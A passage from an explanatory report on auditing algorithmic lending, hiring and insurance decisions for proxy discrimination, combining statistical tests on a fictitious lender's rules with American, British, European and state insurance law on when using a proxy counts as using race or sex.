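The shift is φ − φ′. The lender has no undisputed inputs. In its records of past loans, adding group lowers the district's weight from 5.03 points to 2, a shift of 3.03 points, and gives group a weight of 6 points. So about 60% (3.03/5.03) of the district's weight under Rule 2 comes from standing in for group. The other 40% is the district's own effect.

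Huang and Hooker flag an input only if the shift is statistically significant and amounts to at least 10% of the original weight. The 10% figure is their own judgment, and they advise auditors to fix it before looking at the data. They also correct a common mistake in the significance test. Both coefficients come from the same records, so the variance of the shift is

Var(φ − φ′) = Var(φ) + Var(φ′) − 2 Cov(φ, φ′)

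An auditor who treats the two regressions as independent leaves out the last term, and this omission usually makes the shift look less certain than it is. In the Illinois insurance data, including the term raised the number of flagged companies from 0 to 16 out of 34.

The choice of outcome matters just as much. The lender's coefficients come from actual defaults, whereas Huang and Hooker use the prices that companies quote, which are often all an outsider can get. The test would miss Rule 2 entirely if it used quoted prices or predicted risks, because the district's coefficient would be the same in both regressions. When a fixed rule has no access to group, adding group to a regression on the rule's outputs can shift a coefficient only if the auditor's equation omits one of the rule's inputs or gives one the wrong functional form. To learn how much of a weight comes from standing in for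 group, the auditor needs the outcomes on which the developer trained the model.

Errors in the group labels make proxy reliance look smaller than it is. If 20% of the labels in each of the lender's groups are wrong at random, the coefficient on group falls from 6 points to about 3, and the shift falls from 3.03 points to 0.90. The auditor would conclude that 18% of the district's weight reflects proxy reliance, when the true share is 60%.

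The size of the shift also depends on what the lender records. If the lender recorded the causes of group 2's extra risk and added them to the model, the coefficient on group would shrink, and so would the part of the district's weight that stands in for group. A large shift can therefore be a reason to collect better information about applicants, as well as to change the weight on the district.

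### Removing the proxy part

Rule 3 comes from the second regression:

1. Fit the model with group included: risk = 4% + 2 points for district N + 6 points for group 2.
2. When predicting, give every applicant the average value of group. Half the applicants belong to group 2, so everyone gets 3 points.
3. The prediction is then 4% + 3 = 7% outside district N, and 9% inside it.

The average prediction across all applicants still matches the true average of 7.9%. The lender doesn't need to know an applicant's group to make a prediction, but it does need group labels to train the model, which the law may or may not allow. The legal scholars Prince and Schwarcz (2020) suggest several possible reforms, including requiring companies to use models of this type, which isolate the predictive power of inputs that are not suspect.

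Pope and Sydnor argue for the method on the grounds that it sacrifices less accuracy than banning the disputed input, and this holds for the lender. If the lender dropped district altogether, it would predict 7.9% for everyone, with a typical error (root mean square) of 3.6 percentage points. The typical error is 3.0 points under Rule 3 and 2.6 under Rule 2.

But the repair sometimes changes almost nothing. *Algorithmic Accountability*, by Bartlett, Morse and colleagues, simulates a college that admits students by test score. Half of the 1,000 students are White. The score depends equally on aptitude and family wealth, White families are much richer, and performance at college depends on aptitude alone. Using only the score, the college would judge 465 White students and 13 others qualified. With race in the model and a separate cutoff for each group, the numbers are 248 and 250. If the college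 fits the model with race and then gives everyone the average value for race, the numbers are 468 and 15.

The repair gave the test score the right weight, but the score is the college's only input, so changing its weight can't change how the college ranks students. Wealthy students still have higher scores. Rule 3 with the 8% cutoff has the same problem. Correcting the weight makes more difference when a rule combines several inputs, because it changes how much the suspect input counts relative to the others.

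### Whether an input misjudges qualified people

Bartlett and colleagues would instead exclude any input that fails their "input accountability test". They base the test on *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (1977), in which Alabama required prison guards to meet a minimum height and weight. The state argued that guards needed strength. The Supreme Court accepted that strength might matter for the job but not that height and weight adequately measured it.

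In their illustration, six men and six women apply for a job that requires a strength of 60 out of 100. A height requirement admits all six men and none of the women. Two of those men are too weak for the job, and two of the rejected women are strong enough. Height predicts strength here, but every mistake favors men. A measure of muscle mass also makes four mistakes, but they fall equally on both sexes, so it passes the test.

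The calculation takes two regressions:

1. Regress the input on the legitimate target: height = α × strength + ε. The leftover part, ε, is the variation in height that strength does not explain.
2. Regress ε on sex. The input fails if the two are correlated.

In a simulation of 800 prison employees, women were 35 percentage points less likely than men to meet the height cutoff after the first regression accounted for strength. For muscle mass, the difference was about 1 percentage point and not statistically significant.

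This test examines the input, not the weight a rule gives it, so it can't distinguish Rule 2 from Rule 3 either. Its result can also depend heavily on how the auditor measures the target. If the target is actual default, district N fails by a wide margin, because 20% of the people in group 1 who would repay live there, compared with 70% of those in group 2. But default is partly luck. If the lender could measure each applicant's true risk and used that as the target, the leftover part of the district variable would be about 17 points higher for group 1, and the district would fail for being unfair to group 1. That result agrees with Rule 2's errors, which on average overstate the risk of group 1 and understate that of group 2.

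A biased target causes a different error. If supervisors underrate women and the prison uses their ratings in place of measured strength, the test may pass an input with the same bias. Bartlett and colleagues recommend repeating the test with another measure of the target. In their simulation, biased supervisor ratings failed when checked against muscle mass.

Very large samples also produce false alarms. In a simulation of 2 million employees, women were 0.13 points less likely to meet the muscle-mass cutoff than their strength predicted. This difference was statistically significant even though the researchers had built no bias into the measure. They therefore advise checking the size of a difference before excluding an input because of it.

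### Looking for a proxy inside the program

Datta and colleagues search the rule itself. They describe four ways in which a bank could decide whom to offer a loan, in a city where some ZIP codes are mostly White and others mostly Black:

- The bank uses race openly.
- It makes offers only in the White ZIP codes.
- It makes offers in one White and one Black ZIP code, a selection unrelated to race.
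- It favors the White ZIP codes but also makes offers to people who have shown little interest in borrowing and will probably refuse, which removes the association between race and offers.

The last bank would pass any comparison of approval rates. Suppose half the people in each area want a loan, and the bank makes offers to the interested half in White ZIP codes and the uninterested half in Black ones. Both areas then have a 50% offer rate, but hardly anyone in the Black ZIP codes takes out a loan.

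To catch this, Datta and colleagues break the program into its intermediate calculations. They find proxy use if one of these calculations is closely associated with the protected attribute and changing its result, with everything else fixed, can change the decision. The last bank's program works out whether an applicant lives in a White ZIP code, and that step meets both conditions. In the third program, the corresponding step checks for one White and one Black ZIP code, so its result doesn't indicate race. The whole ZIP code would still indicate race there, so the test requires race and the calculation's result to predict each other.

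They also prove that no definition based only on a program's inputs and outputs can satisfy a set of reasonable requirements for proxy use, so an auditor needs access to the program's internal steps. They leave it to human judgment whether a proxy is acceptable. *Hunting for Discriminatory Proxies in Linear Regression Models* (Yeom, Datta and Fredrikson) offers a similar definition for linear regression models and algorithms for finding the proxies.

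The method is better at finding a hidden calculation than at explaining why it is there. Rule 2 and the lower-cutoff version of Rule 3 both decide by checking whether the applicant lives in district N. Living there has a correlation of about 0.5 with group, so the method will flag both rules or neither, depending on the auditor's threshold. A developer could also rewrite a program to give the same decisions through different steps. In a large neural network, information about race may be spread across thousands of intermediate values, none of which would stand out on its own.

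### Tracing causes

Another approach starts with a diagram of what causes what. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* separates a protected attribute from the things that reveal it, such as a person's name or the languages spoken at home. A decision is suspect if a chain of causes runs from the attribute to the decision through one of these proxies. *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning* (2017) calls this only *potential* proxy discrimination, because two chains can cancel each other out. Under its full definition, a predictor R does not discriminate through a proxy P if setting P to any value leaves the distribution of predictions unchanged:

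P(R | do(P = p)) = P(R | do(P = p′)) for all p and p′

The "do" means that someone sets the proxy's value rather than selecting people who already have it. Deleting the proxy from the model is enough if the proxy has not affected any other input, but a name often has. If employers turned a person down because of her name, her work history is shorter, and her name will still indirectly affect the output of a model that uses only work history.

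*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024) explains that Prince and Schwarcz count a useful correlation as proxy discrimination only if the input predicts the outcome because the protected attribute is itself causally linked to the outcome, possibly through something the company can't measure. If an input merely happens to correlate with the attribute, they treat any resulting harm as ordinary disparate impact. On this definition, 3.03 points of the district's weight count as proxy discrimination because they come from the link between group and default, and the remaining 2 points do not. The coefficient-shift test makes the same division.

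Records alone rarely establish which diagram is right. One auditor may believe that the 2 points come from something about the district itself, such as a distant job market. Another may believe that lenders and employers avoided the area because members of group 2 lived there. Both would obtain the same coefficients but disagree about whether the 2 points count as discrimination. A causal definition requires the auditor to state such assumptions but does not provide evidence for them.

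### Does the score predict race better than success?

*Falsifying Discriminant Validity of Predictive Algorithms* (Coston, 2026) tests an algorithm's finished score. In psychology, a measure has discriminant validity if it doesn't capture something it was not meant to measure. For example, a depression questionnaire should not measure anxiety better than it measures depression. Similarly, a score for admitting students should predict success better than it predicts race or sex.

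A correlation between the score and race is not a failure under this test, since a valid score may correlate with race because of existing inequalities. The score only has to predict legitimate outcomes better:

1. Choose one or more legitimate outcomes and the protected attribute to compare them with.
2. On separate data, convert the score into the best available probability for each of them.
3. For each person, rank the outcomes and the attribute by how large the prediction error is.
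4. Test whether the errors for the attribute rank as worse than chance would explain.

The null hypothesis is that the score predicts the attribute at least as well as it predicts the legitimate outcomes, so the developer has to produce evidence against it to pass. A failure is inconclusive because the sample may have been too small.

Coston tried this on a model that uses law school applicants' admission test scores and college grades to predict whether their first-year grades will be above the median. The legitimate outcomes were first-year grades, final grades and passing the bar exam. The model passed for gender, which was predicted worse than all three outcomes for 46% of students and better than all three for only 2%. It failed for race, which was predicted better than all three for 91%.

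A second model also failed, although its developer used a method designed to remove information about race. The model's correlation with race fell from 0.39 to 0.10, which was lower than its correlation with any of the measures of success. Someone comparing correlations would probably have approved it.

The 91% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because 93% of the students in the data are White. If the score were pure noise, Step 2 would still give every student a 93% chance of being White and about a 50% chance of above-median first-year grades. The prediction of race would then be closer to the truth than the prediction of grades for every White student, which is almost everyone in the data. This may be why the second model failed.

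The AUC is better evidence because it doesn't depend on how common each group is. For the first model it was 0.89 for race, 0.63 for first-year grades and 0.76 for passing the bar, so the model separates students by race better than by success. That is a good reason to examine the model further, but it doesn't prove proxy reliance. Law school grades depend on many things that applications don't record, so even a well-chosen score may predict them poorly.

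The lender's rules show the same limit. District N predicts group with an AUC of 0.75 but default with an AUC of only 0.59. Rules 2 and 3 have identical AUCs because both sort applicants only by district, even though only Rule 2 gives district any weight as a proxy for group.

Coston also examined COMPAS, a score that American courts use to estimate whether a defendant will commit another crime. The test could not establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted being under 25. It also narrowly failed to establish that the score predicted re-arrest better than it predicted race, with a p-value of 0.0255 against a threshold of 0.025, corrected for running two tests. A result this close to the threshold justifies collecting more data, but not concluding that COMPAS measures race.

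### When decisions alone cannot settle the question

No analysis of past decisions can distinguish direct reliance from proxy reliance if the other inputs reveal the attribute perfectly. In that case, every real person's attribute A can be computed from their other inputs X, so A = h(X). Any rule f(X, A) that uses the attribute can then be replaced by a rule g(X) = f(X, h(X)), which doesn't take the attribute as an input but gives every real person the same decision. Sonna and Grastien prove a version of this for rules with yes-or-no inputs.

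If everyone in district N belonged to group 2 and nobody elsewhere did, a lender that declined group 2 and a lender that declined district N would produce identical records, however many applications they handled. The coefficient-shift test would not help either. If default risk were 4% outside the district and 12% inside it, assigning 2 points of the 8-point difference to the district and 6 to group would fit the data exactly as well as assigning all 8 to the district.

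Sonna and Grastien respond by widening the definition of bias. For each decision, they look for a smallest set of facts about the applicant that guarantees the result. If only men in the real population fit those facts, they count the decision as relying on sex, even when sex is not among the facts. In their example, the model rates a man called Yahya as a good credit risk, and the facts that guarantee the rating include being single and wanting a loan for a car. This avoids having to tell the two kinds of reliance apart. But the finding depends on a pattern in one data set. Single women do buy cars, and if one had applied, the same facts would no longer have indicated sex.

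Real inputs seldom reveal the attribute perfectly, so an auditor can look for exceptions. If district matched group for 99% of 2,000 applicants, only the other 20 would provide evidence of whether the lender used district or group. One exception may be enough if the lender applies a fixed rule, but 20 may be too few if loan officers make the decisions and vary from day to day. People who live mainly among another group may also differ from other applicants in income or credit history. If the rule takes group as an input, the auditor can create as many exceptions as needed by submitting applications in which group and district don't match.

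If there is no such field, the auditor can rule out direct reliance and look for a step that reconstructs group, such as a calculation that combines surname with address. Training data from a city where both groups live in similar districts can help separate a district's effect on risk from its role as an indicator of group. The lender could use that data to estimate how much a district like N adds to risk when it doesn't also indicate group. The estimate would carry over only if such districts affect borrowers in the same way in both cities.

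Design records may show why the developer chose the input. Tschantz describes a developer who could reach the required accuracy with either the protected attribute or another input. The other input costs more, so the developer uses it only because the attribute is forbidden. A second developer might choose the same input on its merits and train the same model, so only the developers' notes on what they tried first would show the difference.

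## Decide when using a proxy counts in law as using the attribute

An auditor can establish that about 60% of the weight Rule 2 gives district N comes from the district's link with group 2. No general statute sets how large that share must be before using an address counts as using race or sex. American courts mostly look at why somebody chose the input. British and European courts also consider how exactly the input matches the attribute, and some insurance regulators look mainly at its effect on customers. The classification matters because defendants have fewer ways to justify disparate treatment or direct discrimination, and because US agencies that no longer bring disparate-impact claims still bring disparate-treatment ones.

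### Years of service and age

The leading American case is the Supreme Court's *Hazen Paper Co. v. Biggins* (1993). A paper company fired Walter Biggins, who was 62, a few weeks before he would have reached the ten years of service required for a pension. It replaced him with a 35-year-old. A jury awarded him $565,000 for age discrimination, according to the Los Angeles Times (1993), and an appeals court upheld the verdict.

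All nine justices disagreed with the appeals court's reasoning. Older workers tend to have longer service, but the Supreme Court called age and years of service "analytically distinct" because someone under 40 may have spent a whole career at one company, while an older colleague may be newly hired. An employer can therefore count years of service without considering age. Firing someone to avoid paying a pension breaks a separate pension law but is not automatically age discrimination.

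The justices did not rule out a claim against an employer that uses pension status as a proxy for age, for instance by dismissing people close to a pension because it assumes they are old and wants to get rid of old people. The same dismissal can therefore be lawful or unlawful under the age law, depending on the employer's reason.

An input can even be defined partly by age without legally counting as age. The pension plan in the Supreme Court's *Kentucky Retirement Systems v. EEOC* (2008) gave disabled public workers extra years of credit only if they had not yet qualified for normal retirement. One way to qualify was to reach 55 with five years of service, so some older workers received less than younger ones with the same disability. Five justices held that the plan treated people differently because of pension status, not age, since nothing showed that age had actually motivated the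 difference.

On this reasoning, the fictitious lender has a good defense of Rule 2. District and group are distinct, since 200 members of group 1 live in district N and 300 members of group 2 live elsewhere. The claimant would need evidence that someone chose or kept the district because of who lives there. The coefficient-shift test cannot supply that evidence, because it helps explain why the district's weight is large, not why the lender used the district.

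### Criteria designed to pick out a group

In *Rice v. Cayetano* (2000), the Supreme Court reviewed a Hawaii law that let only "Hawaiians" vote for the trustees of a state agency that ran programs for them. The law defined Hawaiians as descendants of the people who lived on the islands in 1778. The state argued that it was sorting voters by ancestry, not race. The Court held that ancestry was a proxy for race in this law, and that the restriction violated the Fifteenth Amendment, which forbids racial discrimination in voting.

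The definition counted as using race because the state had designed it to single out one people, even if it did not match race perfectly. An earlier version had referred to the "races" of the islands, and the legislators who changed the word to "peoples" recorded that they intended no substantive change.

The boundaries of district N might matter for the same reason. *Rice* is of little help to a claimant if the lender used an existing ZIP code. But if the lender drew the boundary itself, following the streets where group 2 lives, the district would be much more like Hawaii's definition.

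Usually nobody has written down such a design, and courts have to infer it. *Arlington Heights v. Metropolitan Housing Development Corp.* (1977) is the standard guide. A Chicago suburb of 64,000 people, 27 of them Black, refused to rezone land for housing that would have been racially mixed. The Supreme Court listed the kinds of evidence that can reveal a discriminatory purpose, and each has a counterpart in the lender's files:

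- **The effect of the decision.** This is the 50-point gap in approvals.
- **The historical background.** The lender may once have refused mortgages in the same streets.
- **The sequence of events.** It would look suspicious if the lender added district to its model a week after its lawyers made it delete group.
- **Departures from normal practice.** The lender may have skipped its usual checks for this input, or kept it when it would normally have dropped it.
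- **Statements and records.** E-mails, minutes and notes on rejected models belong here.

The claimant need only prove that race was one motivating factor. The defendant can then still win by proving that it would have made the same decision anyway. The suburb won at the first stage because it had applied a zoning policy it had followed for years. For Rule 2, the effect alone would almost certainly not be enough.

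### When race and party coincide

Redistricting law has the most demanding rules for separating race from something correlated with it. Federal courts will hear a complaint that a state legislature sorted voters by race when it drew congressional districts, but not a complaint that it drew them to help one party. Around 90% of Black voters support Democrats, so a map drawn to weaken Democrats can look just like one drawn to weaken Black voters.

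After the 2020 census, South Carolina's Republican legislature wanted to make the state's First District safer for the party. The legislature's mapmaker moved about 193,000 people between the First and Sixth Districts, and took many mostly Black precincts in Charleston out of the First. The Black share of the First District's voting-age population stayed near 17%, and a trial court concluded that the legislature had aimed for that figure.

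In *Alexander v. South Carolina State Conference of the NAACP* (2024), the Supreme Court reversed that finding by six votes to three. A claimant loses if "either politics or race could explain" the boundaries, and courts presume that legislators acted in good faith. The majority thought the steady 17% proved little because it followed from the partisan goal. A Black share of 20% produced a toss-up district, and 21% to 24% produced one that leaned Democratic.

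The claimants' statistical evidence failed. One expert generated 20,000 maps without using race, and on average the First District had more Black voters in those maps than in the real one. But the simulation also ignored party, and in 91% of its maps the district would have voted for the Democratic candidate for president in 2020.

A second expert did control for party, and still found that precincts with more Black voters were more likely to end up outside the district. The Supreme Court objected that he had measured party by the number of votes for Joe Biden rather than by Biden's margin. Legislators who want a Republican district would remove a precinct that voted 400 to 250 for Biden before one that voted 600 to 500 for Donald Trump, even though the second has more Biden voters. If the first precinct also has more Black residents, a regression that counts only Biden votes can make a political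 choice look like a racial one. The expert's models also treated every precinct as movable, however far it was from the boundary.

The majority also faulted the claimants for offering no map that kept the district just as Republican while including more Black voters. Without such a map, it said, a court should assume that the claimants could not draw one.

According to a footnote in the opinion, a legislature that uses race as a stand-in for political preference is still using race, even if it cares only about winning seats. A lender that looked up applicants' race to predict default would also be using race, as *Manhart* already implies.

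### What *Callais* added

*Alexander* concerned the Constitution, which forbids only purposeful discrimination. Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act seemed to offer claimants an easier route, because Congress amended it in 1982 to cover voting practices that result in unequal opportunity. The Supreme Court closed most of that route in *Louisiana v. Callais* (2026). About a third of Louisiana's people are Black, and one of its six districts had a Black majority. After a judge found that the Act probably required a second, the state drew one, and the Supreme Court struck it down as a racial gerrymander.

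The majority reasoned that the Act had not required the second district at all. A claimant under Section 2 now has to do the following:

1. Produce an alternative map without using race as a criterion. The map must also meet every legitimate goal of the state as well as the state's own map does, including its partisan goals.
2. Show that racial groups vote differently in a way that party does not explain.
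3. Offer evidence that bears on intentional discrimination today. Past discrimination and its continuing effects count for much less.

The majority said that claimants do not have to prove intent, only circumstances that give rise to a "strong inference" of it. Justice Elena Kagan, writing for the three dissenters, saw no real difference between the two. She imagined a round district in the middle of a state, 90% Black and solidly Democratic, which the legislature cuts into six slices and attaches to six White Republican districts. If the state says it wanted six safe Republican seats, the claimants' map must have six safe Republican seats too, and no such map can include a district with a Black majority. The claim fails at the first step, although Black voters have lost any chance of electing the candidate they prefer.

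Her example shows the weak point in the majority's method, which is that a defendant free to choose its goals can choose one that only its own plan satisfies. The majority answered that party advantage is a permissible goal that federal courts have no standards for judging, but that answer applies only to elections. The Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Redistricting* (2026) describes the ruling as significantly narrowing vote-dilution claims.

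### How far the redistricting cases could reach

The cases are about voting, but the Office of Legal Counsel has already used their phrase "strong inference" in interpreting Title VII. A court that accepted the parallel might treat a lender's or employer's goal of accuracy the way the Supreme Court treated Louisiana's partisan goal.

Suppose the lender says it wants to make 1,100 loans with no more than 62 expected defaults, which is the result under Rule 2. A claimant who can use only district cannot match both figures with a smaller gap, because every loan moved into district N replaces an average risk of 5.64% with one of 10.67%. Rule 3 would not help, since it would produce 2,000 loans with 158 expected defaults. Fitting it also required group labels, so a court that copied the ban on race-conscious maps might refuse to consider it.

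There are good reasons not to copy the redistricting rules in full. The Supreme Court justified the presumption of good faith by pointing to legislators' oath to follow the Constitution, the gravity of accusing a legislature of racism, and the danger that losing parties will use courts as political weapons. Of these, only the gravity of the accusation applies much to a bank. Racial-gerrymandering claimants must also prove that race was the predominant factor, while Title VII claimants need only prove that it was a motivating factor. And employment law lets judges examine whether a goal is necessary to the business, so a company could not win just by announcing a goal that only its own rule can meet.

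Claimants could use an argument from *Callais*. The Supreme Court described districting as an algorithm whose parameters are the state's criteria. If that algorithm yields many maps with majority-minority districts, and the state has no legitimate reason for rejecting all of them, the inference of a racial motive is strong. Developers usually train many candidate models too. If the lender chose the model with the largest gap without giving a reason, when a dozen others predicted default equally well with a smaller gap, a claimant could make the same argument. The auditor should therefore ask for the rejected candidates as well as the model in use.

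### Criteria that cannot be separated from the attribute

In *James v Eastleigh*, the swimming pool case, the House of Lords split three to two. The council had used the state pension age and never mentioned sex, but among people aged 60 to 64, all of the women and none of the men had reached that age. The majority therefore treated using the pension age as using sex.

This is almost the reverse of *Hazen Paper*, because the House of Lords needed to consider only how the criterion divided people, whereas an American court would first ask why the council had used the pension age.

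For using a proxy to count as using the protected attribute, the two must match very closely. In *Bressol* (2010), a case about foreign students in Belgium, Advocate General Eleanor Sharpston advised the EU's Court of Justice that discrimination is direct when the groups a rule favors and disfavors coincide exactly with the protected categories. In *Patmalniece* (2011), the UK Supreme Court considered a residence test for a pension benefit, which British citizens could pass much more easily than foreigners. Because the test did not match nationality exactly, the court held that the discrimination was indirect and the government could justify it.

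The test is easier to meet in the pregnancy cases. In *Dekker* (1990), the EU court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct sex discrimination, although most women are not pregnant at any given time. It was enough that only women could be refused a job for this reason.

Rule 2 does not meet either standard, because it refuses some members of group 1 and approves some members of group 2.

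*CHEZ* (2015) shows another route to direct discrimination. A Bulgarian electricity company hung its meters about six meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, too high for residents to read. Elsewhere it hung them less than two meters up. The company said it was preventing tampering and theft. The complainant, Anelia Nikolova, ran a shop in the district and was not Roma.

The EU court held that she could bring the claim anyway, because the same measure harmed her too. It left the Bulgarian court to decide whether the company had acted for reasons related to the ethnic origin of most of the residents. If so, the discrimination was direct, even though some residents did not belong to that ethnic group. The EU court pointed to evidence that the company had used high meters only in Roma districts and had relied on "common knowledge" about theft there without documenting it.

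Under *CHEZ*, the 200 applicants from group 1 in district N could sue alongside the 700 from group 2. The lender has a stronger case than the electricity company did, because it has default records for the district rather than just an assumption. But those records also show that most of the district's weight comes from its link with group. A claimant could argue that this part of the weight is a reason related to the origin of most of the residents.

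### The argument that some algorithms discriminate directly

*Directly Discriminatory Algorithms* (2023), by Jeremias Adams-Prassl, Reuben Binns and Aislinn Kelly-Lyth, argues that a model without a race or sex field can discriminate directly. Lawyers had long assumed that it could discriminate only indirectly. The paper distinguishes two routes to direct discrimination in existing British and European cases. Either the criterion is inherently discriminatory, as in *James*, or the attribute influences the decision through someone's conscious or unconscious thinking.

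A model could take the first route by learning a criterion that only members of one group meet. Amazon's experimental résumé screener, which Reuters reported on in 2018, marked down graduates of two women's colleges. Everyone who lost points for attending those colleges was a woman, so the pregnancy cases are a good analogy. A model may take the second route by copying biased people's decisions. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes a medical journal's comment that the British medical school's program was "not introducing new bias but merely reflecting that already in the system". If the admissions staff had discriminated directly, it is hard to see why the same decisions should count as indirect discrimination when a program repeats them. On either route, the company would generally lose the chance to justify its model.

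*Unlawful Proxy Discrimination* (2024), by Hilde Weerts with the same three scholars, proposes a test for the first route. The claimant must show that the input has proxy capacity, meaning a link with the attribute close enough for the law to treat them as inseparable, and that there is proxy use, meaning that the model relies on the input as a proxy. Under this test, a model does not fail merely because its data contain a women's college, and an input only loosely correlated with sex does not count as sex.

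District N predicts group with an AUC of only 0.75, so Rule 2 would not meet the capacity requirement. It would probably meet the second requirement, because most of the district's weight comes from its link with group. Rule 3 would meet neither requirement if a court read "use" in that sense.

The main objection to the capacity test is that it makes liability depend on small differences in the data. If all 900 applicants in district N belonged to group 2, refusing them would begin to look like direct discrimination with no defense. If one member of group 1 then moved in, the same refusal might become indirect discrimination that the lender could justify, even though the people refused would be no better off. Accepting a match of, say, 99% would solve this case, but no court has chosen a figure, and one person could still change the result near any cutoff.

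It is also unclear what the "criterion" is in a model with hundreds of inputs. The claimant might point to a single input, an internal combination of inputs, or the final score. A combination can match the attribute much more closely than any single input, so this choice could decide the case. The four scholars can reply that courts already face these problems with human rules, as *Patmalniece* shows. That is true, but human rules usually have few enough parts for a judge to see which one determined the outcome.

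### A proxy that nobody chose

Suppose a developer gives training software 500 possible inputs, none of which is group, and the software selects district because district predicts default. Nobody at the lender checks which inputs the software used. The result is Rule 2, and the lender refuses all 900 applicants from district N. Has the lender treated those applicants differently because of group?

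One argument that using the proxy counts as using the attribute is causal. If the two groups had been spread evenly across the city, the district would have added only the 2 points that come from the district itself. The predicted risk there would have been 9%, under the cutoff of 10.5%, and the lender would have approved everyone. The refusals therefore depend on where group 2 lives. Under *Manhart* and *Bostock*, liability also doesn't require hostility, and it would be odd if a company could avoid liability by having software find a substitute that its managers aren't allowed to look for.

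The reply is that this changes a whole city, while the law protects individuals. *Bostock* requires a court to change one thing about one person. If an applicant in district N belonged to group 1 instead of group 2, Rule 2 would still refuse her. By that measure, group membership is not a but-for cause of any refusal.

Another reply is that the district is a proxy for the causes of Group 2's extra risk, which the lender does not record, and that group is merely another marker of those causes. *Manhart* weakens this reply, because sex was also only a marker for whatever makes women live longer, and charging women more was still unlawful. But the employer in *Manhart* openly sorted people by sex, whereas under Rule 2 neither a person nor a formula has sorted anyone by group.

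The first argument may also apply too broadly. Almost every model omits some cause of the outcome that is more common in one group, and the weights on its other inputs absorb part of that cause's effect. If any such shift in weights counted as disparate treatment, nearly every trained model would involve it, leaving little for disparate impact to cover.

For these reasons, an American court would probably treat the unexamined Rule 2 as a case of disparate impact. The dismissal of Mobley's intentional-discrimination claims against Workday supports this view. A British court could treat use of a proxy as use of the protected attribute without finding intent, but only if the proxy matched the attribute exactly or the reason for using it was connected with the protected group.

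The lender's legal position changes once an auditor tells it how much of the district's weight comes from the district's link with group. Suppose the lender could switch to the corrected weight but keeps the old one because its predictions are more accurate. It might rely on *Feeney* and say that it kept the rule in spite of its effect on group 2. But the extra accuracy exists only because the district indicates group, so the lender has knowingly kept the weight for what it reveals about group. That looks closer to the exception in *Hazen Paper*, where an employer uses pension status because it tracks age. No court has settled the point. An audit report should give the size of the proxy part and the date the company learned of it, and the company should record why it kept or changed the weight.

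### Regulators that name proxies

Insurance regulators have gone further than the courts, partly because insurers have always priced by group statistics. Colorado passed a law in 2021 on insurers' use of outside consumer data, such as purchasing habits, credit scores and locations, and of models built on such data. Under the law, an insurer discriminates unfairly, whether or not it intends to, if the data correlate with race, sex or another protected attribute, their use leads to a disproportionately negative outcome for that group, and the outcome exceeds the "reasonable correlation" with losses and costs. The state's first detailed rule, in 2023, required life insurers to set up governance and testing, and Colorado extended it to car and health insurers in 2025.

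If the fictitious lender were an insurer and defaults were claims, whether Rule 2 passed would depend on how one measured "reasonable correlation". Losses are 5.03 points higher in district N than elsewhere, and Rule 2 charges for exactly that difference, so it passes on a plain comparison. Among people of the same group, losses are only 2 points higher in district N, so on that comparison Rule 2 charges for 3.03 points too many. The statutory definition does not specify whether to hold group constant.

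Under a circular letter that New York's financial regulator issued in July 2024, an insurer should be able to show that outside data do not serve as a proxy for a protected class in a way that leads to unfair or unlawful discrimination. It should also check for disproportionate effects, explain any it finds, and then look for a less discriminatory alternative. This puts the burden of proof on the insurer from the start, whereas *Alexander* and *Callais* put it on the claimant. An insurer using Rule 2 would have to explain the 50-point gap before anybody sued.

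Huang and Hooker point out that the statistics these two states specify amount to tests for proxy discrimination and conditional disparity, although neither state names its criterion. Huang and Hooker connect proxy discrimination with indirect discrimination, while Adams-Prassl and colleagues place some of it under direct discrimination. An insurer's auditor should not assume that a finding of "proxy discrimination" under a state rule establishes disparate treatment elsewhere.

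The US Justice Department also names proxies explicitly in its July 2025 guidance to organizations that receive federal money, but its examples concern diversity programs. The guidance treats a neutral criterion as unlawful when an organization selects it because it correlates with race or sex, or uses it intending to favor or disfavor people on that basis. The examples include requirements for "lived experience", essays about overcoming obstacles, and recruiting in places or at institutions chosen mainly for their racial composition. The guidance describes its recommended practices as non-binding.

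### The same reasoning in both directions

The idea of a proxy can also apply to practices that help minorities. If an employer discriminates by avoiding a neighborhood because Black people live there, recruiting there for the same reason may also be discrimination. The Office of Legal Counsel likewise regards neutral measures meant to change an organization's racial balance as intentional discrimination against whichever group loses places.

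The clearest test so far involved a selective public high school in Virginia. In 2020 the school board dropped the entrance exam and reserved places for the best students at each middle school. The Asian American share of offers fell from 73% to 54%. Parents argued that the board had used the middle schools as a proxy for race. A federal appeals court rejected the claim in 2023, finding neither a disparate impact on Asian American applicants nor an intent to discriminate against them. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in 2024. Two justices dissented, and the Office of Legal Counsel now cites their dissent.

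A test based on purpose can be neutral in wording and still catch efforts to narrow a gap more often than efforts to exclude people. Organizations usually discuss efforts to narrow a gap in minutes, policies and press releases, but they seldom write down that they are using a proxy to exclude people. A company whose model learned a proxy from data may have nothing to write down. In *Callais*, Louisiana lost its second majority-Black district largely because it openly admitted why it had drawn the lines. When a legislature says it drew them for party advantage, challengers have to disprove that explanation.

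If the lender replaced Rule 2 with Rule 3, it could face a claim from members of group 1. At the original cutoff nobody would lose a loan. But predicted risk for the 1,100 applicants outside district N, 800 of whom belong to group 1, would rise from 5.64% to 7%, and they would face higher interest rates if the lender set rates by predicted risk. The group 1 applicants might then argue that the lender had raised their rates to improve its numbers for group 2. The lender could answer this better if its records showed that it made the change to remove a weight that acted as a proxy for group membership, and that it had not picked the new weight to reach a target approval rate.

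## Compare selection rates, test the justification and look for alternatives

A claimant who cannot show that using a proxy counts as using the protected attribute may still have a claim for disparate impact. That claim starts by comparing selection rates, the share of each group's applicants whom the employer hires or the lender approves. If the rates differ enough, the company has to justify its rule, and the claimant can then point to a better one.

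### The four-fifths rule

Under the four-fifths rule, the auditor divides a group's selection rate by the highest group's rate. A ratio below 0.8 suggests adverse impact. With Rule 2, the fictitious lender approves 80% of group 1 and 30% of group 2, a ratio of 0.375. To reach 0.8 without changing group 1's rate, it would have to approve 64% of group 2.

The ratio does not account for sample size. If an employer hires 4 of 10 women and 6 of 10 men, the ratio is 0.67, which fails. But if the employer had picked 10 of the 20 at random, a gap at least this wide would have appeared about 66% of the time. Hiring one more woman and one fewer man would bring the ratio to 1.

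A large sample can have the opposite problem. Suppose a lender approves 88% of one group and 90% of another, with 100,000 applicants in each. The ratio is 0.98, well above 0.8. But the standard error of the difference is 0.14 percentage points, so the gap is about 14 standard errors from zero, far more than chance would explain. If the lender had approved the first group at the second group's rate, 2,000 more people would have been approved.

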